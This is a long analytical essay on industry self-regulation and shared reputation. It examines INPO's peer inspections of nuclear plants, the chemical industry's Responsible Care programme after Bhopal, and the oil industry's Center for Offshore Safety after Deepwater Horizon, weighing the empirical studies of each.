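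The safety gain may be smaller than first estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. The effect of a sale shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition did no visible harm is stronger than the evidence that it made reactors safer.

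Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO throughout, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it. The comparison does weaken the idea that peer inspection works only for companies with guaranteed prices. But Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules or at a plant that is about to close permanently. She adds that owners' own interest in safety is not enough, because the law limits what they must pay after a catastrophe.

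### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole beside it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant in.

The NRC had known that reactors of this type could develop such cracks and had asked owners to inspect for them by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the agency to let it wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money. Congress's auditors found that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer and had therefore asked fewer questions.

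INPO's failure is harder to reconstruct because it doesn't publish its evaluations of individual plants, so outsiders can't readily check whether its inspectors noticed the acid deposits or how they rated the plant. Whatever they told FirstEnergy, the company did not clean and properly examine the lid in time. After the discovery, INPO told its members that people throughout the plant's organisation had slipped from upholding high standards to justifying minimum ones, partly because they focused too much on short-term production. In November 2004 INPO issued principles for a strong safety culture, and according to the NRC report its teams now review safety culture at every plant evaluation.

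Davis-Besse also shows the limits of the profit motive. An owner who wants to avoid outages will fix a pump that keeps tripping the reactor. But the corrosion wasn't tripping the reactor, and looking for it meant shutting the plant down. The number of unplanned outages could have kept falling until the lining burst.

### Secret ratings

INPO keeps its plant ratings within the industry, so the public sees only industry-wide figures. People living near a reactor can't learn from a median capability factor of 93% whether other operators think that reactor is badly run. Outsiders also can't check whether INPO grades too generously, or whether a poor grade leads to repairs.

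INPO answers that its inspections depend on frank conversations with a plant's staff, who need to know that INPO will use what they say privately and constructively. It argues that if outsiders misused its reports, members would tell it less and it would be less candid about what needs fixing. INPO also expects members to keep its reports out of lawsuits. NRC employees may watch some evaluations, but only if the member agrees.

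I find this persuasive for interviews and inspectors' notes, but less so for the final grade. INPO could publish one number per plant, a few years late, without exposing anybody's remarks. Executives would then have more reason to argue over the number, and visiting inspectors might hesitate to give a fellow utility the worst grade if a newspaper would eventually print it. But if everything stays secret, the public has to rely on INPO's own assurance that the system works, and INPO answers to a board composed mostly of its members' chief executives.

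### Whether the regulator and the industry became too close

POGO argued in the mid-1990s that the public could not rely on the NRC to catch what INPO missed, which would make secrecy matter more. By its count, utilities had not yet made 76 high-priority safety improvements at 62 or more plants, and the NRC had not verified another 389 that utilities said they had finished. Since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring anything. Some inspectors told the agency's inspector general in 1993 that managers discouraged them from finding violations. The companies, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events reported for that year.

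The Nation says that enforcement weakened further after Republicans won Congress in 1994 and threatened the agency's budget, and that fines and citations had dropped markedly by the end of the decade.

These accounts come from advocates, and their figures could have other explanations. An issue closed without new requirements may have turned out to be minor, and fewer fines could mean fewer violations. The risk of an unplanned outage also fell during part of the period in which POGO says the NRC was giving way. Davis-Besse is better evidence for the critics, because the NRC put off an inspection there that would have found a dangerous fault. The case also suggests how having two overseers can provide less protection than it appears to, if each assumes that the other is checking.

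### INPO and the NRC in 2025 and 2026

INPO now has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and some 375 permanent and borrowed staff. Its teams visit each plant about every two years, and it monitors performance data between visits. Since 2021 it has concentrated on the plants it considers most likely to decline and has asked less of the strongest ones. This saves effort, but a plant with an undeserved good rating now also gets less attention.

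The NRC relies on INPO for some of the operating data it uses to oversee reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had also in effect delegated to INPO some of its authority over operations and maintenance training programmes. Nieh called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify plans for fewer federal inspections.

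Some of that reduction has already happened. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), NRC staff acknowledged cutting inspection hours in 2025 by telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure. Inspectors had previously aimed for a higher "nominal" number, which the NRC describes as a conservative target. The NRC still expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. For 2025 it put 90 of 95 reactors in its top safety category and the other five in the second, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, but it had also viewed Davis-Besse favorably. If plants heed INPO's warnings partly because the NRC can close them, fewer federal inspections could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

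New companies are a further difficulty because INPO can't compel them to join. In April 2026 only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, also in the pilot, said it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Many of these firms have never built a reactor, and Morris thinks newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape. Place told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if they stay outside. The need for insurance may still push them towards INPO's standards.

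## Chemical makers after Bhopal: the Responsible Care programme

Unlike INPO, the chemical industry's trade association never included the whole industry. In 1990, the first full year of its safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied belonged to the association. These members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants. Partial membership limited what the code could do for the industry, but it let researchers compare members with non-members.

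The disaster that prompted the code happened in the early hours of 3 December 1984, when a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Estimates of the death toll range from 2,000 to 10,000, and tens of thousands of people were injured. Union Carbide claims that somebody sabotaged the plant, while others blame poor maintenance and a badly trained employee. No other company made methyl isocyanate in the United States, so American rivals could truthfully have said that this accident could not happen at their plants, but this difference did little to help them.

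### What Bhopal cost other companies

The public had judged chemical companies as a group for some time. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey from the early 1980s in which Dow Canada measured opinion of the company at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people farther away thought of Dow whatever they thought of the chemical industry, so Dow's own good conduct hardly affected their opinion. American industry polls found much the same. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Bhopal doesn't explain all of this change, because other accidents and scandals occurred in the same decade.

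Nash suggests in *Industry Codes of Practice* that chemical makers were so exposed partly because they sell mostly to other manufacturers, so people hear about the risks of their products without noticing the benefits. She notes that the public thinks better of drug makers, presumably because people feel better after taking their pills, even though one 1998 estimate put deaths from the side effects of medicines at more than 100,000 a year in the United States. The drug industry had no plans for a code of its own.

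Investors made finer distinctions than the public, at least at first. In *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995) divided listed American chemical companies into those that used cyanates or isocyanates, chemicals related to the gas that escaped at Bhopal, and those that did not. The table gives each group's cumulative abnormal return, the gain or loss beyond what the market's movement would predict.

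| Period | Union Carbide | Users of related chemicals | Other chemical firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five trading days | −25.7% | −1.9% | −1.2% |
| First twelve trading days | −31.3% | −2.8% | −1.4% |
| After about a month | −25.7% | +1.1% | +0.2% |

The companies with similar chemicals lost more, as one would expect if investors were worried about which company might have the next accident. But the gap is too small to be strong evidence of this. Judging by the daily errors that Kalra and colleagues report, chance alone could easily move the first group's returns by a percentage point over five days. Both groups also recovered all their losses within a month. On this evidence, Bhopal was disastrous for Union Carbide's shareholders but hurt those of other chemical companies only briefly.

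Bhopal did more lasting damage by changing how investors reacted to later accidents. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, each of which injured or killed somebody, and excluded Bhopal itself. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%, not far short of the 1.4% that the company responsible for an average accident lost over the whole period. A Monsanto manager complained at the time that even a minor spill now made the front page.

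The size of the jump is less certain than these figures suggest. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% is based on a handful of accidents. The 30,000 observations are also much less independent than they look, because hundreds of them come from the same accident and the same week of market news. *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007) does support the direction of the result, though, finding that the share prices of other chemical companies became more volatile after the disaster.

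Investors may also group companies by the materials they handle rather than by industry. Diestre and Rajagopalan tested this in *Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization*, using 78 industrial accidents with toxic chemicals and 270 manufacturers that were not involved in them. The more a company used the chemical in an accident, the more its shares fell. The effect was larger if regulators had already imposed sanctions on that chemical, or if the company resembled the one that had the accident in its location or in the other chemicals it used. The effect was smaller where users of the chemical had their own association. If this is right, a trade association may cover the wrong set of firms. A furniture maker and a pesticide maker that use the same solvent could be more exposed to each other's accidents than two members of the chemical association that use different chemicals.

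### A Canadian statement of good intentions

Responsible Care began in Canada before Bhopal. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, whose members made nearly all of the country's chemicals, adopted a non-binding one-page policy statement. A dozen companies signed it publicly in 1983, after the extent of the contamination at Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, had become clearer. The association then asked the rest to sign. Several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement as the standard of reasonable care. The programme also raised worries about competition law, but the federal Competition Bureau looked at it twice and gave a favourable opinion both times.

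In 1984 a poll showed wide public distrust of the industry, and the Bhopal disaster followed. The association made the commitment a condition of membership that year. According to Moffet and colleagues, the companies wanted to win back the public and avoid the sort of regulation they saw spreading in the United States. The Canadian government was already reviewing its law on toxic substances.

To put the statement into practice, six task forces of company experts drafted codes covering a chemical's whole life, from research to waste. They took the drafts to a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders that included environmental and labour advocates, and the average draft went back and forth six or seven times. The finished codes had 152 elements. The Canadian association required members to report their emissions in 1993, and in 1994 it began sending outside teams to verify members' performance. Regional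 groups of executives put pressure on companies that lagged behind.

The Canadian association also asked one member to leave because it was not carrying out the required public outreach. The American association says it has never expelled a member. A second company left the Canadian association after a disagreement about advertising. It may matter that the expulsion was over outreach and not over pollution or an unsafe plant.

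### The American version, and how little it checked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles, including responding to communities' concerns, promptly reporting hazards to officials and the public, and helping other companies that handle chemicals. Six codes with more than 100 management practices put the principles into effect. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), distribution, employees' health and safety, and "product stewardship" (looking after a chemical once it has left the plant).

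The codes prescribed practices for companies to follow but set no specific targets for results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste and releases but did not specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but in practice it telephoned slow companies and offered help.

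Enforcement became a little stricter over time. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to implement every practice, and let one of its committees see which members were behind. Board members and staff then contacted those companies, some of which reportedly resigned. From 1998 each member had to publish at least one performance goal and report progress towards it. In June 2000, according to Nash, the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. This resembles the private ranking of nuclear plants, except that no insurer or regulator backed it.

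### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

The worked example at the start of this account predicts that companies with the most to lose will adopt a costly practice first. King and Lenox found something similar among the programme's members in 1990, which tended to be larger, more concentrated on chemicals and better known than other firms. They measured fame by the share of a group of New York business students who recognised the company or its brands. But members also tended to work in dirtier lines of business, and they polluted more than other firms of their size in the same line. The companies most in need of help may have joined to get it, or they may equally have joined to deflect criticism.

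To see which, the two scholars followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants have had to report their emissions since 1987. A pound of one chemical can be far worse than a pound of another, so they weighted each by its toxicity:

*E* = Σ *w*ᶜ*e*ᶜ.

Here *e*ᶜ is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that a plant released in a year. The weight *w*ᶜ is one divided by the number of pounds at which federal law requires a spill to be reported. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic substances counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

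Members had committed to continuous improvement, but they improved more slowly than non-members. On the firm-level score, they fell behind by 0.045 a year, or about 6% of the typical spread between firms (0.8). The difference is easier to see in total emissions. From 1990, non-members sped up their annual reductions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by less than two. Over this period, the toxicity-weighted emissions of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half.

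One possible innocent explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly in the early years and so looked dirtier than they were. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the estimate had the same sign but was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it used little data. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make members improve faster, rather than that it slowed them down.

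*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to improve on earlier studies. They thought the earlier data on plants' output were poor, because a plant whose production fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the form. They also worried about self-selection. If the companies that join are those that find it hard to cut pollution, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them.

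They therefore looked for factors that push a company into the programme without affecting the plant under study. If local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Its Louisiana plant would then end up in the programme too, but New Jersey's politics should not change that plant's emissions. Comparing plants that were in the programme for such reasons with similar plants outside it should show the effect of the programme rather than the type of company that joins.

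The study measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. The estimated effect of membership on pollution was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, so a large benefit is very unlikely. Some versions of the analysis found an increase of 7 to 9%, significant only by a loose standard, which would outweigh the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. The programme significantly reduced pollution at about 1% of participating plants. These tended to be the dirtiest, which fits the idea that laggards can learn from their peers.

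Some of the factors used to predict membership, such as having belonged to the association before 1989, could also be related to how a company runs its plants, which would bias the estimate. The results barely changed when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger varied these factors, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Non-members may also have picked up cleaner methods from members, in which case the comparison would miss some of the programme's benefit. Even so, two studies using different methods found no reduction in members' pollution relative to other firms'.

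### Accidents became less costly to rivals

Meanwhile, things had improved a good deal for the companies' shareholders. According to Barnett and King, the spillover from an average accident fell from about 1.1% to a negligible level after 1989.

Many things changed around 1990, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the programme had an effect. People might have been forgetting Bhopal, for example, but when Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their equations, it explained nothing further. The comparison between members of the association and non-members is better evidence. Before the programme, an accident at a member cost other firms about one percentage point more than an accident at a non-member, perhaps because members were better known. Once the programme was running, that difference disappeared. A general fading of public alarm should have reduced the harm from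 everybody's accidents, not particularly from members'.

After an accident at a chemical plant, the shares of other Responsible Care members fared no better than those of companies that had never joined. The programme seems to have limited how far the damage spread beyond the company that had the accident, which benefited members and non-members alike.

Barnett's study found, by contrast, that members' share prices became less volatile after the programme began, while non-members' did not. Both findings can be true, because a company's shares can fall as much as another chemical company's after any one accident and still fluctuate less over the year. But the findings have different implications for whether membership benefited a company individually.

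Barnett and King credit outreach with calming investors, even though the programme did not reduce pollution. Most of this outreach came under the first of the six codes, on community awareness and emergency response. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and got to know local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. The association also improved Chemtrec, its emergency centre, which connects firefighters with people who know the chemical involved. Someone who already knows what a plant makes and what could go wrong there learns less from an accident, and so has less reason to think worse of every other plant. Barnett and King did not measure any of this outreach, so this explanation fits the data but remains only plausible.

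### Reputation, pollution and safety

The least flattering interpretation is that Responsible Care was a publicity campaign. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used the association's formerly confidential documents and concluded that the programme's purpose was to stave off regulation. The evidence so far fits that interpretation quite well, since the industry's reputation recovered within a few years and pollution fell no faster at member firms than elsewhere.

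But pollution is an odd test for a programme that began in response to a gas leak. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plant managers may have given priority to the process safety code, which their pollution study didn't cover. In a separate paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that participation cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by more than half. Serious accidents are much rarer than emissions, which makes any such estimate less reliable, and it would be good to see other researchers replicate the result. Still, it makes it hard to dismiss the whole programme as advertising.

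These results are consistent with each other if companies took care over the conduct that could hurt their rivals. An explosion at one plant made investors sell shares in other companies. Routine emissions, most of them legal, seldom had that effect. King and Lenox make a related point: pollution harmed members of the association only by harming their shared reputation, whereas overfishing depletes the fish that other fishermen depend on. Peers therefore had a reason to ask one another about valves and emergency plans, and much less reason to ask about a legal discharge of solvent. The process safety code could make accidents rarer and public outreach could make each one less damaging to rivals, and a company could do both without reducing its routine emissions.

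This supports the theory of shared fate more than the pollution studies alone would, but it also shows that a shared reputation protects the public only against harms that the public blames on the whole industry. People living beside a plant might reasonably care more about the pollution they breathe every day than about those harms.

### Why members stayed

If non-members got the same protection from spillovers, it is puzzling that members kept paying, since a sensible manager might have dropped out and kept the benefits for free. In Canada the association raised its dues sharply soon after the programme began, and companies had to train staff, write procedures and consult their neighbours. Michael Lenox's 2006 work, which Barnett and King cite, found that the industry gained from the American programme even though members were not cutting pollution faster than others.

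Few members left. The number of American members in King and Lenox's data had grown from 130 to 160 by 1996, and they found no sign of clean companies leaving to avoid being associated with dirty ones. This is probably partly because the biggest firms, like the one in the worked example, have such a large stake in the industry's reputation that they gain from protecting it even if others free-ride. The code also came with membership of a trade association that did other useful things, such as lobbying. Companies that were already members before 1989 would have had to give those up to escape the code.

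Past membership seems to have mattered even more. For an otherwise average plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated a 1.7% chance of being in the programme if its owner had been outside it the year before, and a 91% chance if its owner had been a member. A company that has already set up the procedures saves little by leaving, and leaving might look bad to customers and regulators.

Pressure from customers may also have kept members compliant. Chemical companies buy a great deal from each other, and some scholars have argued that the large ones used this to make smaller suppliers comply. Barnett and King note that, apart from a few anecdotes, nobody has observed this happening. However, the chemical distributors' association, which has its own code, does have a written rule requiring members to stop doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent with the code. Losing its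 largest buyer would matter even to a supplier that doesn't care about the industry's reputation, so this threat can work where the threat of expulsion would not.

The simplest explanation is that the American programme required very little in its first years. A company could stay in good standing by filling in a self-assessment form. That would explain why so many companies stayed and why membership had so little effect on their emissions.

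### Outside certification

Critics had complained from the start that nobody independent checked whether members did what they said. The American association first responded in 1994 by introducing a voluntary review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked that a company had a system for meeting the code. For example, it confirmed that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but did not assess whether the plan would work.

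From 2002 the association required third-party certification. It grew stricter even though the spillovers that had prompted the programme were apparently tiny by then, which on a simple view of shared fate should have made members less interested in policing one another. Barnett and King suggest an explanation. Published studies had reported that members were not cutting their pollution, and the programme's leadership changed partly as a result. Some members reportedly faced discipline for lax behaviour. Members now shared the reputation of the programme itself, and academics were damaging it with findings from a federal database.

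These studies can't show whether certification improved matters. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data stop in 2001, and they leave it to others to test this. They say only that it would be premature to rely on programmes that, like the earlier one, lack outside checks or penalties to reduce pollution.

Canada looks at first like evidence in favour. The association there had outside verification eight years earlier, and its members reported that by 1999 their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, were 63% lower than in 1992, although output had grown. They also reported that emissions of known carcinogens had fallen 72% and discharges of heavy metals to water 74%, that injuries at work had declined steadily, and that transport accidents had become less frequent and less severe. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of the programme, though often a weaker one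 that did not bind every member of the national association.

These are the industry's own figures, and they have no comparison group. The American industry also cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in under a decade, before certification existed, and firms outside the programme did at least as well as those inside. In Canada, new government reporting rules, a separate voluntary scheme on toxic substances and legal limits on some chemicals also put pressure on firms to cut emissions. Moffet and colleagues accept that Responsible Care can't be credited with all of the reduction. The members and outsiders they spoke to agreed on a more modest and more believable claim, that the programme had got every member to make cuts, where otherwise a few leaders might have made most of them.

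An auditor who certifies a management system can confirm that a company has set targets and assigned people to meet them, but a company with a sound system can still get mediocre results. King and Lenox could measure results only because American law had required plants to publish their emissions since 1987, two years before the programme existed. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

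## Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon: the nuclear model in a competitive industry

On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and oil poured into the sea until engineers capped the well on 15 July. The presidential commission on the disaster wanted oil companies to inspect each other, as nuclear operators did. The companies had a strong motive to do so, because the government had halted drilling on their rigs as well as BP's. But they also competed with each other in a way that electric utilities in 1979 did not.

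### How the damage reached other drillers

On 28 May the Interior Department suspended most new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months. A federal judge blocked the order on 22 June. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar*, he objected that the department seemed to treat every deepwater rig as an imminent danger because one had failed. The department issued a second order on 12 July, due to last until 30 November.

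A federal report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), gives three reasons for the second order. Officials wanted time to introduce new safety measures, and time for companies to work out how to contain a deepwater blowout. The response to BP's spill was also using all the available equipment, so nobody could have dealt properly with another spill. That last reason would have applied even if every other company had been drilling faultlessly and the public had known it.

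The same report estimates that the moratorium cut drilling operators' spending by $1.8 billion over six months and temporarily reduced Gulf Coast employment by up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and main lobbyist, publicised a figure of more than 19,500 jobs in *New Study* (2010). The federal economists thought their own estimate was probably too high, because worries about safety would have slowed drilling even without the moratorium.

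Companies outside the moratorium suffered too. At a September 2010 hearing of the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship (2014), Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana complained that regulators had approved seven new shallow-water wells since the moratorium began, down from 49 in the five months before it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's final report, cites early reports that insurers raised premiums by up to 50% for deepwater rigs and by 15 to 25% for those in shallow water.

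Investors seem to have feared the government's response more than the accident. Hunsader, Javine and Dickens, in *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon*, found no significant share-price reaction to the explosion, perhaps because nobody yet knew how bad it was. But the moratorium lowered the share prices of the companies involved and of others that specialised in drilling or servicing wells. Sabet, Cam and Heaney (2012) also found that the moratorium reduced the value of a range of firms well beyond BP and its subcontractors.

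Consumers, by contrast, mostly blamed BP. In *Penalties for industrial accidents*, McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022) compared BP's survey scores, on a scale from −100 to +100, with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other brands chosen to match BP's scores before the spill. BP fell more than 50 points behind, recovered about half of that within 18 months, and had not caught up by the end of 2017.

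They then built a similar control for each of eight other oil brands, using no oil companies in the controls, and measured the gap between each brand and its control. BP's gap was over 12 times as large after the spill as before, while no other brand's gap grew noticeably. Even Arco, a brand BP owned at the time, showed no sign of damage. The test could miss a small loss, though. Shell's gap was about half as large after the spill as before, which means its control was a poor match to begin with.

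McGuire and colleagues also found no decline in other oil firms' stock returns, but they studied brands that sell petrol, over periods of a year or more. The drilling contractors that lost work in the summer of 2010 do not sell petrol to motorists. Motorists could avoid BP and buy from Shell, but the Interior Department had to decide whether any company should drill in deep water. In this case, shared fate depended much more on the regulator than on the public's opinion of each company.

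### Four companies at the same table as BP

On 15 June 2010 the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business testified to Congress beside the head of BP America. They hoped to prevent drilling limits, new regulations and higher taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010). Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil called the accident a dramatic departure from industry norms and said, "We would not have drilled the way they did." Petroleum News reported that the other three also criticised BP's well.

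Some evidence supported their argument. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and a year later a neglected BP pipeline spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil in Alaska. Chevron and Shell appear among the companies that lost control of a well in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, but ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips do not.

The Oil Spill Commission found many faults that extended beyond BP. Halliburton had supplied cement for the well even though the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own tests, and Halliburton companies had worked on most of the world's deepwater wells. Transocean, whose crew missed signs that the well was failing, was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both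 places. BP's safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent until the blowout, so a rival's good record offered limited reassurance.

The rivals' argument was weakest on what would happen after a blowout. Tillerson admitted that the industry was "not well equipped" to deal with a major spill, and Representative Bart Stupak replied that the others were just as unprepared as BP, according to Courthouse News. Even a company with a better-designed well had no ready means of stopping the oil if the well failed.

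### Why the commission wanted an INPO for oil

The Oil Spill Commission reasoned that the reputation of the whole industry, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst members. The government would never pay enough to hire inspectors as expert as the oil companies' own staff, so careful companies could not count on it to find the careless ones. The companies could easily afford a body like INPO.

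The commissioners wanted this in addition to stronger regulation. They cited electric utilities that had opposed rules on coal ash and promised to manage it under a voluntary plan. The federal government stepped back, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

They also noticed that the government had an unusually good way to prevent free riding. It manages the oil under federal waters on the public's behalf, and companies need a lease to drill for it. Joining a trade association is optional, but the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of getting a lease.

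The nuclear model was hard to apply offshore. American reactors stand at fixed sites and use a few known designs, while rigs move between depths and rock formations, and their equipment keeps changing. Oil companies range from global giants to small independents. They bid against each other for leases, and a better drilling method can be worth a great deal. Michael Bromwich, the head of the offshore regulator, warned that companies might not let an inspection team see their technical secrets. Executives also wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

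The commission replied to some of this that nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. That is a fair point, but utilities with local monopolies had few secrets to keep from each other. Nuclear operators also help pay for each other's accidents. The law on oil spills instead made each company liable for all of its own clean-up costs and up to $75 million in damages, with no cap on damages if it had been grossly negligent or had broken regulations. Congress considered raising the cap after the spill, but smaller operators feared they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled.

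For years API had resisted a federal rule requiring every operator to have a complete safety management system, although many of its members already worked under such systems in the North Sea. Industry representatives told the commission that API's safety standards had come to reflect what almost any operator could easily achieve, and the government had copied many of those standards into its regulations. The commission therefore considered it essential to keep the new institute separate from API.

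API objected that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *The spill report* argued that public doubt, fair or not, would hold up leases and permits, so companies should give the nuclear model serious attention.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. The Center writes requirements for safety audits and accredits private firms to carry them out, but doesn't inspect rigs itself. Before accrediting a firm, it checks the firm's procedures and observes it auditing an operator, according to Offshore magazine's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*.

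The audits examine an operator's safety and environmental management system, the procedures it uses to identify hazards, train people and manage changes. In October 2010 the Interior Department made these systems compulsory by adopting the rule that API had resisted. It later required independent outsiders to lead the audits, according to Offshore magazine's *Achieving Sustainable Safety Objectives with SEMS* (2014). The Center therefore accredits the auditors for a federal requirement that applies to both members and non-members. It also offers certificates to companies that pass and, according to API's *Key Improvements to Offshore Safety*, collects and shares safety data so that companies can learn from incidents.

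By 2022 the Center had accredited five audit firms, and its members accounted for about 75% of offshore working hours, according to World Oil (2022). It had recently changed its fees because API members had to pay separate dues to join. An industry-written article in Hart Energy says the change removed a financial obstacle and encouraged companies such as Apache and Arena Offshore to join. If a membership fee was enough to keep an offshore oil producer out, the producer can't have had much to lose by staying out.

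| Feature | What the commission recommended | What the industry built |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from API | Part of API |
| Inspectors | The institute's own staff, with experts on loan from companies | Private audit firms that the Center accredits |
| Starting standard | API's recommended practice on safety management, updated and measured against the best in the world | Later editions of the same API practice |
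| Coverage | The riskiest operations first, then more; members must bind their contractors | Voluntary membership, open to operators and contractors |
| Use of results | Share findings within the industry; possibly report scores to boards and insurers | Pooled data, shared lessons and certificates |
| Pressure to comply | Chief executives and boards, with access to leases as a possible lever | Loss of a certificate; the government enforces the audit rule |

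The Center doesn't appear to have anything like INPO's private ranking of plants in front of chief executives, or INPO's link to the companies' insurer. Sanctions come mainly from the federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which can order extra audits and act on shortcomings under eCFR's *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S*.

One advantage of outside auditors over INPO's inspectors is that they do not work for a competitor, so an operator can show them its equipment with less fear of giving away secrets. But an audit firm depends on operators for business, and its stake is in its own reputation rather than the industry's. It also has no rig of its own on which to use better methods it sees during an audit.

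### Whether the Center made drilling safer

In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine called on the industry to establish an independent offshore safety organisation with no advocacy role (*Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016). The commission had asked for essentially the same thing five years earlier.

There is little evidence on results. Operators have had to send the government yearly safety figures since March 2011, and BSEE's *Latest SEMs News* announces an analysis of the fourth round of compulsory audits. But the figures begin after the blowout, when the new rules were already arriving, so there is no earlier baseline to compare them with. The audits, like the chemical makers' certification, check procedures rather than results.

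An improvement in safety would be hard to detect from accident counts. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control from 1996 to 2009, or about 56 per decade. If reforms cut the risk by a quarter, the expected count for the next decade would be about 42. Chance alone could easily move a count of 56 by seven or eight either way, so even ten years of data would be only weak evidence of a change. Less drilling could produce the same drop.

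Crediting the Center would be harder still, because it began work just as the government reorganised its regulator and introduced new drilling rules and compulsory management systems. Comparing members with non-members wouldn't isolate the Center's effect, because both need the same audits and the companies that join may already be more careful. None of the evidence here separates the Center's effect from that of the federal rules.

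### Paying together to contain the next blowout

The four companies that had distanced themselves from BP at the hearing did share the cost of one expensive precaution. On 21 July 2010 they committed $1 billion to a system for capturing oil from a blown-out well. ConocoPhillips promised in *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010) that the system could start moving within 24 hours, work in 10,000 feet of water and contain 100,000 barrels a day. The four companies set up the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and had an interim system ready the following February. By the end of March 2011 the non-profit had ten members, including BP, each with an equal share and vote, according to Massey (2011).

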